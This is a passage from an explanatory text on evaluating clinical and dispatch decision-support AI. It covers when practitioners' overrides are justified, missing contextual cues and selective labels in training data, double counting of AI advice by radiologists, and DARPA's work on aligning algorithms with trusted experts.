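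Most reasons for making an exception are much weaker than a broken leg. Suppose the formula predicts that the professor will go on each of 100 evenings, and he goes on 90 of them. He has a broken leg on one evening and looks tired on 20 others, and he still goes on 16 of those 20.

| How the colleague predicts | Correct predictions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the formula | 90 |
| Overrides it for the broken leg only | 91 |
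| Overrides it for the broken leg and for tiredness | 79 |

Tiredness is a real cue, since the professor stays at home on 20 percent of tired evenings and only about 6 percent of the rest. But he still goes out on 80 percent of tired evenings, so the colleague who predicts that he will stay at home whenever he is tired makes 12 more mistakes than the one who ignores tiredness. A practitioner may therefore notice something relevant that the system lacks and still be wrong to override it.

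The probability cut-off for acting is 50 percent only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. For a suspected cardiac arrest, it may be about 2 percent. Suppose the software estimates a 1 percent chance of arrest and advises a routine response, but something in the caller's voice raises the true probability to 4 percent. The dispatcher is right to send the full response, even though 24 out of 25 such calls will not be arrests. The same cue would be far too weak to justify withholding an ambulance that the software recommended.

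People tend to find too many exceptions, partly because every case has unusual details and it is easy to connect a few of them into a story. Kahneman and Klein point out that confidence often depends on how coherent the story is rather than how good the evidence is, so weak evidence that all points the same way can be very convincing. Correct and incorrect intuitions also feel the same. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt no less sure that he understood each candidate.

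People can also count the same fact twice. A doctor may reduce the recommended dose because the patient has kidney disease, not realising that the recommendation already accounts for it. A broken leg justifies an exception partly because the colleague knows that the formula leaves it out. One clinician in the sepsis study had assumed that the advice depended on the pressure in the veins near the heart, but the chart explaining the advice didn't mention it. Users who don't know which facts the software uses can't tell when they have information it lacks.

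Some critics of formulas go further and deny that group statistics apply to individuals at all. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent from such a home does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of doing so. He is right that more information could change the figure, but without it, 80 percent is the best available estimate, and someone who rejects it usually relies on a vaguer one from memory.

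### When to trust expertise

Kahneman, who documented errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein, who studied its successes, agree on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler set similar conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

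These conditions apply to particular tasks, not to whole professions. The table applies them to five judgements.

| Judgement | Valid cues | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch: which route is blocked | Strong | Fast; the crew is held up or gets through |
| Dispatch: whether a caller is describing a cardiac arrest | Mixed; some callers describe something else | Often none |
| Intensive care: whether fluid will raise blood pressure | Fairly strong | Within an hour or two |
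| Intensive care: whether a treatment choice will save the patient | Weak | Slow, and mixed with the effects of other treatments |
| Rare disasters: whether a damaged skyscraper will stand | Possibly strong, but hardly anyone has learned them | Almost none |

An evaluator should therefore give more weight to a dispatcher's overrides about roads than to their overrides about diagnoses. Intensive care doctors can learn from experience how patients respond to fluid, but learning which choices save lives is much harder. Sivaraman and colleagues describe the effect of individual treatments on a septic patient's outcome as largely unknowable.

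People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience when their actions affect the outcomes they learn from. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by examining their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. The resulting cases seemed to confirm his intuition.

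In rare disasters, neither condition is likely to hold. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire in which the structural heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged. A commander has had no opportunity to learn the relevant cues. Software has a similar problem, because a formula also needs a body of similar cases and stable conditions. Klein argues that experts are often good at recognising that a situation is abnormal. If he is right, an institution in a disaster might trust a commander who says the software's advice no longer applies, without assuming that her alternative is better.

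### Intensive care clinicians and sepsis advice

The 2023 sepsis study shows in detail how clinicians depart from AI advice. It used a version of the AI Clinician, a published model that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The model groups patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations for the next four hours. No one had tested prospectively whether following its recommendations improves outcomes.

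Each clinician treated four past patients while thinking aloud, the first without AI and the other three with it. The researchers picked moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients. The clinicians chose whether to increase, decrease or maintain each of the two treatments.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | The advice never changed a decision |
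| Negotiate | 12 | They sometimes took parts of the advice and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least some part every time |

Decisions matched the AI's advice on both treatments about 42 percent of the time when participants saw it and 33 percent when they didn't, so the advice appears to have had little effect. However, the interviews suggest it had more influence than this comparison shows. One doctor broadly accepted a recommendation to start a vasopressor, but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug a couple of hours later if the blood pressure had not responded. A yes-or-no measure would count that as a rejection.

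Agreement with the senior doctors' majority choice fell from 63 percent without the AI to 50 percent with it. This is weak evidence that the AI made decisions worse. The researchers defined the majority choice from senior doctors' decisions without AI, so part of the 63 percent follows from that definition. The unaided case always came first, and the differences were not statistically significant.

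Few of the reasons participants gave for rejecting advice were specific to the patient, as a broken leg would be. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the standard guideline, which is to give fluid first. One said, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." That rule covers all patients, and Sivaraman and colleagues note some evidence that early vasopressors could help. Five clinicians compared the AI's advice with their own usual practice. Others objected to the doses, and one compared the suggested 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". This is a fair complaint about how the designers had divided up the doses, but it would apply to any patient.

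The study could not have shown that bedside knowledge improves decisions, because participants had roughly the same information as the AI. Of the four patterns, Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest to appropriate reliance, because clinicians who negotiated saw a range of reasonable options and could reject parts of the advice for specific reasons. But they also found that clinicians tended to trust the AI to the same degree whatever kind of patient they were treating, whereas someone good at spotting exceptions would trust it more for some patients than for others.

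### Triage in British general practice

A study of live use shows other reasons for departing from advice. *Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) evaluated software that helps family doctors' practices in the UK sort patients' online requests. A patient fills in one of about 100 questionnaires. A set of clinical rules then suggests which team should handle the request, how urgently, and whether by phone, video, text or in person. Staff can accept all three suggestions with one click or change any of them.

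Staff need to know about the practice as well as the patient. Demand and staffing changed from hour to hour, and some practices closed the online form once they had received as many requests as they could handle. If the suggestion is a face-to-face appointment but the only doctor in the building has just gone home ill, booking a phone call may be the receptionist's best option. A reviewer who sees only the patient's answers would probably mark that decision as an error.

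The evaluation found possible time savings, depending on how a practice already worked, but no evidence that triage had become more or less accurate. Wilson and colleagues had no definitive reference answers for live cases, and they report no figures on how often staff changed the suggestions. The study therefore can't show whether the changes were justified.

It does show how counting changed decisions can mislead. Before introducing the suggestions, the developer replaced eight urgency labels based on time, such as "3-day", with three descriptive ones: urgent, soon and routine. Each old label had a matching new one, so the proportions should have stayed about the same. They shifted significantly, even though no algorithm was involved. An evaluator who compared decisions before and after the whole project could have attributed this shift to the AI.

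Practices also differed in how much staff could learn from their decisions. In some of the busiest practices, doctors took turns at triage, so they also saw patients whom colleagues had sorted. This gave them some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. Elsewhere, administrative staff sorted patients with clinical support, and an evaluator should not assume that their overrides are as reliable as the doctors'.

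### Finding out what experts notice

Before testing a system, an evaluator can find out which cues practitioners use and compare them with the system's inputs. The usual method is cognitive task analysis, a set of interview techniques in which an expert goes back through specific incidents. Asking experts how they make judgements in general is less useful because they often don't know what guides them.

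Kahneman and Klein describe a study of neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses could not say how they did it. The researchers questioned them about particular babies and found cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

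An interview study of this kind can't show how often a nurse suspected an infection in a healthy baby. People also remember their successes better than their false alarms. An evaluator should treat the cues as hypotheses and have staff record them for every baby over a few months, before anyone knows which babies are infected. The records will then show how often each cue correctly signalled an infection.

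### Recording departures and reasons

Sivaraman and colleagues argued in 2025 that people often rely on only part of a system's advice, so once the system is in use, the evaluator needs a record of what people did with each part. In the 2023 study, two researchers coded the think-aloud transcripts using 23 categories of behaviour and discussed any differences.

A hospital could use a simpler scheme. Suppose the software recommends giving 500 ml of fluid and starting a vasopressor now, but the doctor gives 1,000 ml and starts the vasopressor two hours later. The evaluator would record that the doctor accepted fluid as a treatment, changed the amount, and delayed the vasopressor. The evaluator should decide in advance how late a treatment can start and still count as delayed acceptance. The evaluator also needs a comparison group without the advice, because many doctors would have started the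 vasopressor then anyway.

People should record their reasons for rejecting a system's advice before anyone knows the outcome. A dispatcher could choose from a short list after the call: the system lacked a fact, it had a fact wrong, its advice conflicted with standard practice, no suitable unit was available, or the advice simply seemed wrong. If the system lacked a fact, such as a road closure, she should state it so that someone can check it later.

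The reason staff give for overriding the advice may not be the real one, and they may learn which answer gets them through the form fastest. Comparing overrides with a sample of cases in which staff followed the advice can help. If dispatchers report as many missing facts when they follow the advice as when they reject it, those facts probably don't explain the overrides.

### Blinded review of overrides

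The remaining difficulty is hindsight. People who know how a case ended tend to think the ending was easier to predict than it was. A reviewer may blame a doctor for rejecting the advice if the patient died, but praise the same decision if the patient survived. In the earlier example, reviewers who judged by outcomes would condemn 24 of the 25 dispatches made at a 4 percent risk, although all 25 were correct.

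To reduce this problem, reviewers should see only what people knew at the time. They should not know the outcome, or which option came from the AI and which from the practitioner. Several reviewers should judge each case independently. The sample should also include cases in which staff followed the advice, because reviewers can't otherwise find exceptions that staff missed.

Hiding this information creates another problem, because reviewers who see only the electronic record lack the same particulars as the software and will tend to agree with it. The evaluator can ask each reviewer for two verdicts, one from the record alone and one after learning an additional fact, such as the closed bridge, without being told who reported it. If the verdict changes, the fact mattered. This method doesn't work for a general impression, which nobody can add to the file.

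Individual verdicts become more useful when the evaluator groups them by the reason staff gave. The figures below are invented.

| Reason given at the time | Overrides | Practitioner's choice better | AI's choice better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the system lacked, later confirmed | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Standard practice | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| General impression | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 300 | 153 | 147 |

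Overall, overriding the AI improved only six more decisions than it worsened. But overrides based on a confirmed fact improved 36 more decisions than they worsened, while those based on a general impression worsened 30 more than they improved. A hospital with these results would have reason to protect overrides based on confirmed facts, add the missing facts to the software where it can, and ask for a second opinion before staff act on an impression.

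The hospital should not dismiss every impression, though. The neonatal nurses could not explain their judgements at first either, and a few people in the third row may have a similar skill. To find them, the hospital would have to follow individuals over many cases. Twenty overrides would be too few, because a nurse who was right in 12 of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent.

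## What happens when contextual cues are missing from the training data

The dispatcher's knowledge of the closed bridge was useful because the software lacked it. A model learns from records that people made for other purposes, and those records omit much of what people knew and did at the time. Some omissions make the model's predictions less precise, while others make a prediction badly misleading in ways that an ordinary accuracy test may not detect.

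### What the records leave out

| What is missing | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Things people see or hear but don't write down | A patient mentions taking blood thinners | Patients with different risks get the same score |
| Local resources | The nearest free ambulance is behind a closed bridge | The advice is impossible to follow |
| Treatment already given | Patients with a dangerous condition went straight to intensive care | The condition looks safe |
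| Reasons for past decisions | A doctor skipped a blood test because the patient looked well | A missing result looks like a sign of good health |
| Outcomes of people nobody tested or treated | Only patients who worried a doctor had a heart examination | The model learns from an unusual group |

The blood thinner example comes from *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), a study of emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. These drugs can make severe bleeding worse, but the standard risk score for such patients doesn't include them. They may also be missing from the electronic record of someone who has had little contact with doctors.

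*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicted deaths from the records of pneumonia patients. The database stored blood urea as zero when it hadn't been measured, and the model treated zero as a sign of low risk. The researchers infer that doctors typically didn't order the test for patients who appeared healthy. This pattern is useful only while doctors keep choosing whom to test in the same way. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, very ill patients would also have a zero in their records.

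### A thousand patients with the same record

Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, and 50 of them have a dangerous condition. A sign that nobody records, such as greyish skin, divides the 1,000 patients into two groups.

| | Patients | Cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| Sign absent | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The model is perfectly calibrated and gives every patient a risk of 5 percent. Suppose also that treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 10 percent, which means that treating a real case does nine times as much good as a needless treatment does harm. The software then recommends treating nobody, so all 50 cases go untreated. A clinician who uses the sign treats 100 patients, including 32 of the 50 cases. She treats the other 68 needlessly, but the benefit to the 32 outweighs the harm to the 68.

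A better algorithm or a million more patients would not help, because nothing in the records separates the two groups. In general terms, let X stand for the recorded inputs, U for the unrecorded ones and Y for the outcome. The model can at best estimate P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the record, while the clinician may be able to use P(Y | X, U). The model's figure is an average of the clinician's figures, weighted by how common each value of U is:

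P(Y | X) = sum over u of P(Y | X, U = u) × P(U = u | X)

In the example, 0.05 = (0.32 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.9).

A missing cue affects the decision only if it moves some patients across the treatment threshold. With a threshold of 1 percent, the software and the clinician would both treat everyone, and with a threshold of 40 percent, neither would treat anyone.

The clinician also has to recognize the sign reliably. Suppose she notices it in only 50 of the 100 patients who have it, and thinks she sees it in 180 of the other 900. She then treats 230 patients, of whom about 20 have the condition. That is 8.5 percent, which is below the threshold, so she does more harm than software that treats nobody. An evaluator therefore has to test both whether the cue exists and whether practitioners use it well.

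### Treatment that makes a dangerous condition look safe

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Caruana and colleagues report that one method, which produced readable rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below the average. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML*, a set of lecture slides, that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Software that classed them as low risk could have led hospitals to send them home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

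One of the project's data sets described 14,199 patients using 46 features, none of which recorded intensive care. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care and mostly survived, so a low predicted risk would have counted as correct.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers judged them too risky for patients. If the readable rules contained the asthma pattern, the networks almost certainly did too, and nobody could inspect them for other similar patterns. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight, so that someone could correct the weight for asthma by hand.

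Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same data. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so on these data the model's readability did not reduce its accuracy. It also showed that a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for similar reasons. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, also mentions heart disease and suggests that the neural network of the 1990s had learned the chest pain and heart disease patterns without anyone knowing.

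A readable model helps only if someone notices a suspicious pattern. Even then, the correction is partly guesswork. An expert can delete the apparent benefit of asthma from the model, but records of patients who mostly received intensive care can't show how many would have died at home.

### Predictions that come true because staff act on them

Past treatment can mislead a model before a hospital installs it. Afterwards, the model's own advice changes who gets treated, which can make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that uses tumour growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. It then treats only the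 patients with the best prospects, who are those with slow-growing tumours. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

An example with invented figures shows how this affects the model's score. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy does not affect survival in patients with a slow-growing tumour.

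| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 70 | 70 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 50 | 30 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients have died, and the model's AUC has risen because the two groups now differ more. The hospital could not have foreseen this from its historical records. It had given every patient radiotherapy, so the records did not show how patients fared without it.

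A calibration check would detect a change here, since the model predicted that 50 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30 percent did. But helpful models lose calibration too. If a model predicts a 30 percent risk of a heart attack and doctors respond with effective treatment, perhaps only 10 percent of these patients will have one. The predicted risk is then too high because the prediction led to treatment that worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model was well calibrated on past data and stays so after a hospital starts using it, then it has not changed treatment in any way that affected patients' outcomes.

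The proof assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. Real treatment decisions vary more, and drift in calibration has many other causes. Even so, a hospital that monitors only accuracy could keep a harmful model and withdraw a beneficial one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get the model, then comparing how the two groups' patients fare.

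### Outcomes known only for some people

Sometimes the outcome itself is missing for most people because someone decided not to investigate. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if staff decide to follow up on the call.

Suppose that doctors order a definitive test only for the 100 of the 1,000 patients who have the unrecorded sign, and 32 test positive. A model trained on these results can't detect the sign, so it assigns a 32 percent risk to every patient with the same record. It now recommends treating all 1,000 patients, 950 of them needlessly. If an evaluator checks the model against past patients with test results, it will again look perfectly calibrated.

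The problem can also reverse a model's ranking of patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs) to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Confirming the diagnosis requires catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. An alarming ECG can be reason enough for the procedure, but patients with normal ECGs usually have it for some other reason, such as severe symptoms or an abnormal blood test. Among patients who had the procedure, those with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill. A model trained only on patients who had the procedure can learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of illness.

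Schubert and colleagues trained three large ECG models on catheterised patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass within 10 days. Among catheterised patients, the AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770. Nobody knows which of the untested patients had the syndrome, so for these patients the researchers checked instead whether the scores predicted death and other major cardiac events within 30 days. The AUC was between 0.381 and 0.478. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients who had such an event tended to get lower risk scores than those who didn't.

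Major cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for the diagnosis, since not every missed case leads to an event and some events have other causes. A second experiment suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Models trained to detect forms of the disease that show clearly on an ECG kept an AUC of 0.680 to 0.709, but a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without changing the ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Schubert and colleagues conclude that developers should choose an outcome the inputs can reveal, and that evaluators should test a model on everyone it will be used for, not only on those who had the definitive test.

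*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can measure the accuracy of either people or machines on cases without a known outcome. To work around this, a hospital can follow untested patients for later events, as Schubert and colleagues did, or ask experts to judge every case. It could also test a random sample, if the test is safe enough.

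### Testing whether people have extra information

Practitioners often claim to know things that the data leave out. Comparing their accuracy with a model's doesn't show whether they do, because a person can have valuable extra information and still be less accurate overall. Alur and colleagues devised a test that separates whether people have extra information from whether they are more accurate than the model.

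Researchers used records of 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. The standard risk score combines nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, which meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of discharge. By this standard, the doctors were right 55 percent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time, with almost the same sensitivity (98 percent, against 99 for the doctors).

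The test looks for differences between patients whom the score can't tell apart:

1. Find pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions, then count the errors across all pairs.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all of the shuffled versions, the doctors were using something beyond the nine facts.

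A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. Of 1,000 identical pairs, 44 met these conditions. The doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it in 42 of those pairs, and the other patient in 2. If the doctors had known nothing more than the nine facts, the split should have been roughly even.

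This is strong evidence that the doctors had useful information the score lacked. It does not show that they used it well, since they admitted 86 percent of patients when only about 42 percent had an adverse outcome. A model with access to the whole electronic record might have had the same information. Being in hospital may itself make an urgent procedure more likely, which would make the doctors look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that this matters less here because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure.

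A similar approach is to test whether adding people's decisions to a model's inputs could improve its predictions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured this kind of gain for several image-recognition models. Human decisions added information to every model. Every model also contained information that the human decisions had not used, which made up at least 20 percent of the total available from both.

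### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Alur and colleagues worked with past decisions, so they couldn't control what the doctors knew. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the condition, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The AI used only the X-ray.

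Radiologists gave a probability for each abnormality, and the researchers measured how far it was from a reference answer. To set that answer, they averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists and counted the abnormality as present if the average was above 50 percent. Access to the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0 percent. This improvement is small, but it shows that the history contained useful information that the X-ray did not. The figure may overstate the benefit, though, because the five specialists had also seen the history, which favours radiologists who saw the same notes.

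The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them. With the AI, the radiologists' estimates moved 18.3 percent closer to its predictions. The advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. The radiologists had the information needed for a better decision but combined it badly, since a statistical combination of their own estimates and the AI's predictions would have outperformed both, with an AUC of 0.88 compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

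### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute part of the problem to double counting, in which people treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence when both come from the same source. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that quadruples the odds to 4 to 9, or a 31 percent probability. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 31 percent. If neither has any other evidence, the right answer is still 31 percent. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as a second, independent finding quadruples the odds again, to 16 to 9, or 64 percent.

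Double counting can even push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist has studied the X-ray and puts the risk at 50 percent, while the AI reports 30 percent. Because 30 percent is well above the usual 10 percent, she treats it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate. But the AI's prediction is based on the same X-ray, which she has already taken into account. If the AI is reliable, its lower figure means she should probably lower her estimate. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of mistake when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent. Their estimates rose on average, although using the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

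To measure the errors, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to estimates that the same radiologists gave for the same patients with and without the AI:

log odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds without AI

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists' behaviour fitted best with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and with the AI's evidence counted in full, as if it didn't overlap with their own. They gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have given to independent evidence. This doesn't make up for ignoring the overlap, because giving the AI too little weight makes a step in the wrong direction smaller but doesn't reverse it.

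Ignorance of the AI's inputs can't explain this, because Agarwal and colleagues had told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, shown them 50 examples of its output, and made them pass a comprehension test. People may therefore need to practise combining the evidence and get feedback, but the experiment did not test whether that works.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that when radiologists behave like this, most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. They don't claim that this applies to every kind of AI, and a hospital may be unable to let software decide alone. The result is still a reason to test a system on cases where its predictions are uncertain, because the AI's advice did harm in such cases.

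A team can also gain less when the person and the AI rely on the same information. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a decision-maker can guarantee an improvement when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, meaning that the two tend to err in opposite directions. A person who knows a patient's history has a better chance of correcting the mistakes of an AI that sees only images than a person who looks at the same images.

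### Showing context beside the recommendation

If people use the AI's output badly, designers could show them the facts behind it. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compares this with the more common approach of explaining the recommendation. The study used data from 180 people recruited online, who chose between planned trajectories with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Each person saw information about the situation that the AI had used, a sentence explaining the AI's choice, both, or neither.

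Final decisions agreed equally well whether participants saw explanations or facts about the situation, but those who saw the facts relied less on wrong advice and were better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The explanation for a wrong recommendation supported it, whereas the facts gave people something to check it against. Both kinds of help made the task more mentally demanding. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, an earlier experiment on the same idea, also found less over-reliance, along with better performance.

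Srivastava and Feigh reused data from their previous experiments for the context group and the group without help, so they did not randomly assign people to all four groups. The participants were also not experts working under pressure. More importantly, the context consisted of recorded inputs, X, which the AI already had. The experiment shows that such information can help people check an AI's advice, but not whether they would make good use of information the AI lacked. The clinical history in the radiology experiment is a closer test of that, and its benefit was small.

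### Whether richer inputs solve the problem

Developers can reply that many cues are missing only because older models couldn't use them. Current models can use free text, speech and images as well as tables of measurements, so much of what counted as U ten years ago can now be part of X. For example, the clinical history that helped the radiologists was already in the hospital's files, and a model that reads text could use it. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the main obstacle to building large data sets of this kind is that US privacy rules require people to review the text manually. Their experiment therefore can't show how much advantage radiologists would keep over an AI that also reads the notes.

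Speech is also becoming usable. The Norwegian stroke model, for example, works partly from the words of emergency calls. But if a caller describes the wrong condition, as some did in the cardiac arrests that the Copenhagen model missed, even a more capable language model can't correct the mistake from the words alone.

Clinical notes have a similar limit, because they contain only what a busy clinician thought worth writing down. They also contain the clinician's opinions. If a doctor writes that a patient looks septic and a language model then reports a high risk of sepsis, the doctor may take this as confirmation, although the model has only repeated her suspicion. Adding notes to a model's inputs can therefore make double counting worse. It can also inflate the model's score on past records, unless the evaluator removes every note written after the model would have given its advice.

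Other gaps will remain no matter what data a model is given. The ECG models in Schubert and colleagues' study used the heart's electrical signal directly but still ranked untested patients worse than chance. Adding the symptoms and blood results that led doctors to order the procedure would probably help. However, no note, recording or image contains the test result of a patient nobody tested, or shows how an asthma patient in intensive care would have fared at home. Learning these outcomes requires a trial, or at least a change in which patients the hospital tests.

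A hospital can adapt the test that Alur and colleagues used to measure how much of the missing information richer inputs supply. They note that the test can match cases on a particular model's prediction instead of on a list of facts. An evaluator would pair patients to whom the old model gives the same probability, check whether doctors' decisions still separate those who need treatment from those who don't, and then repeat this with the new model, which has the richer inputs. If the doctors' advantage disappears, the new inputs probably include the information they were using. If it remains, the evaluator can interview the doctors about the pairs they got right to try to find out what they noticed.

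## Agreement with trusted decision-makers when no answer is agreed

More information settles some disagreements between experts, but not all. Suppose a lone medic has time to treat either one severely wounded soldier or three moderately wounded ones. The severely wounded soldier will die without treatment and has a 60 percent chance of surviving with it. Each of the other three has a 70 percent chance without treatment and a 90 percent chance with it. Either choice saves 0.6 lives on average. One experienced medic may treat the soldier in the greatest danger while another treats the three, even though both accept these figures.

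The outcome doesn't show who was right. The medic knew beforehand that the severely wounded soldier had a four in ten chance of dying despite treatment, so a death wouldn't show that she chose wrongly. An evaluator has no reference answer for the medic's decision and can't calculate accuracy or a switching ratio.

### Matching a person instead of an answer

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called In the Moment to build and evaluate algorithms for difficult decisions. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) defines a decision as difficult when trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists, and people face uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values. The programme measures alignment instead of accuracy, where alignment is how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of trusted people.

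The idea comes from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so evaluators compare an algorithm's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. If the algorithm stays within that range over many trials, the evaluators consider it comparable to a human. The analogy with triage is imperfect. An outline in the middle of the range is probably a good one because radiologists are all looking for the same edge, but the two medics have different priorities, and a compromise might satisfy neither.

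The programme therefore tries to measure those priorities, in five steps:

1. People respond to short scenarios, called probes. Each probe forces a choice that reveals one attribute, such as how much weight a person gives to saving the most lives.
2. Analysts turn each person's choices into a profile.
3. Developers set an algorithm to a target profile.
4. The algorithm makes its own decisions in similar scenarios, and a score measures how well they match the person's.
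5. People review the decisions of several algorithms and report how much they trust each one, or which they would delegate to.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe one team's version of the profile and the score. They represent an attribute as a probability distribution instead of a fixed trait, because a medic who usually tries to save the most lives will sometimes do otherwise. To compare the person's distribution P with the algorithm's distribution Q, they use a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

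divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M), where M is the average of P and Q

KL(P, M) = sum over x of P(x) × log₂(P(x) ÷ M(x))

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. As a simplified example, suppose a medic chooses the option that saves the most lives in 80 percent of probes. An algorithm that does so in 50 percent of probes has a divergence of 0.07 from her, and one that does so in 20 percent has a divergence of 0.28.

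A low divergence means two decision-makers have similar tendencies, but they can still disagree on individual cases. If the medic and the algorithm each depart from the most-lives option in 20 of 100 probes, but never in the same ones, the divergence is zero even though they disagree on 40 probes.

Accurate profiles also require a lot of data, which Cohn and colleagues estimate at 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario. They used fewer and smoothed the results statistically, but smoothing can't supply missing information, so a profile based on 10 probes, for example, would still be very uncertain.

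### Setting a language model to a profile

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, introduced a dataset of 62 triage scenarios for testing whether a language model can adopt a profile. The scenarios cover six attributes: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing care for current patients, moral desert (favouring patients who behaved well), and utilitarianism. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the options as high or low on an attribute. The score is

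alignment accuracy = scenarios where the system picks an option with the target label ÷ all scenarios for that attribute

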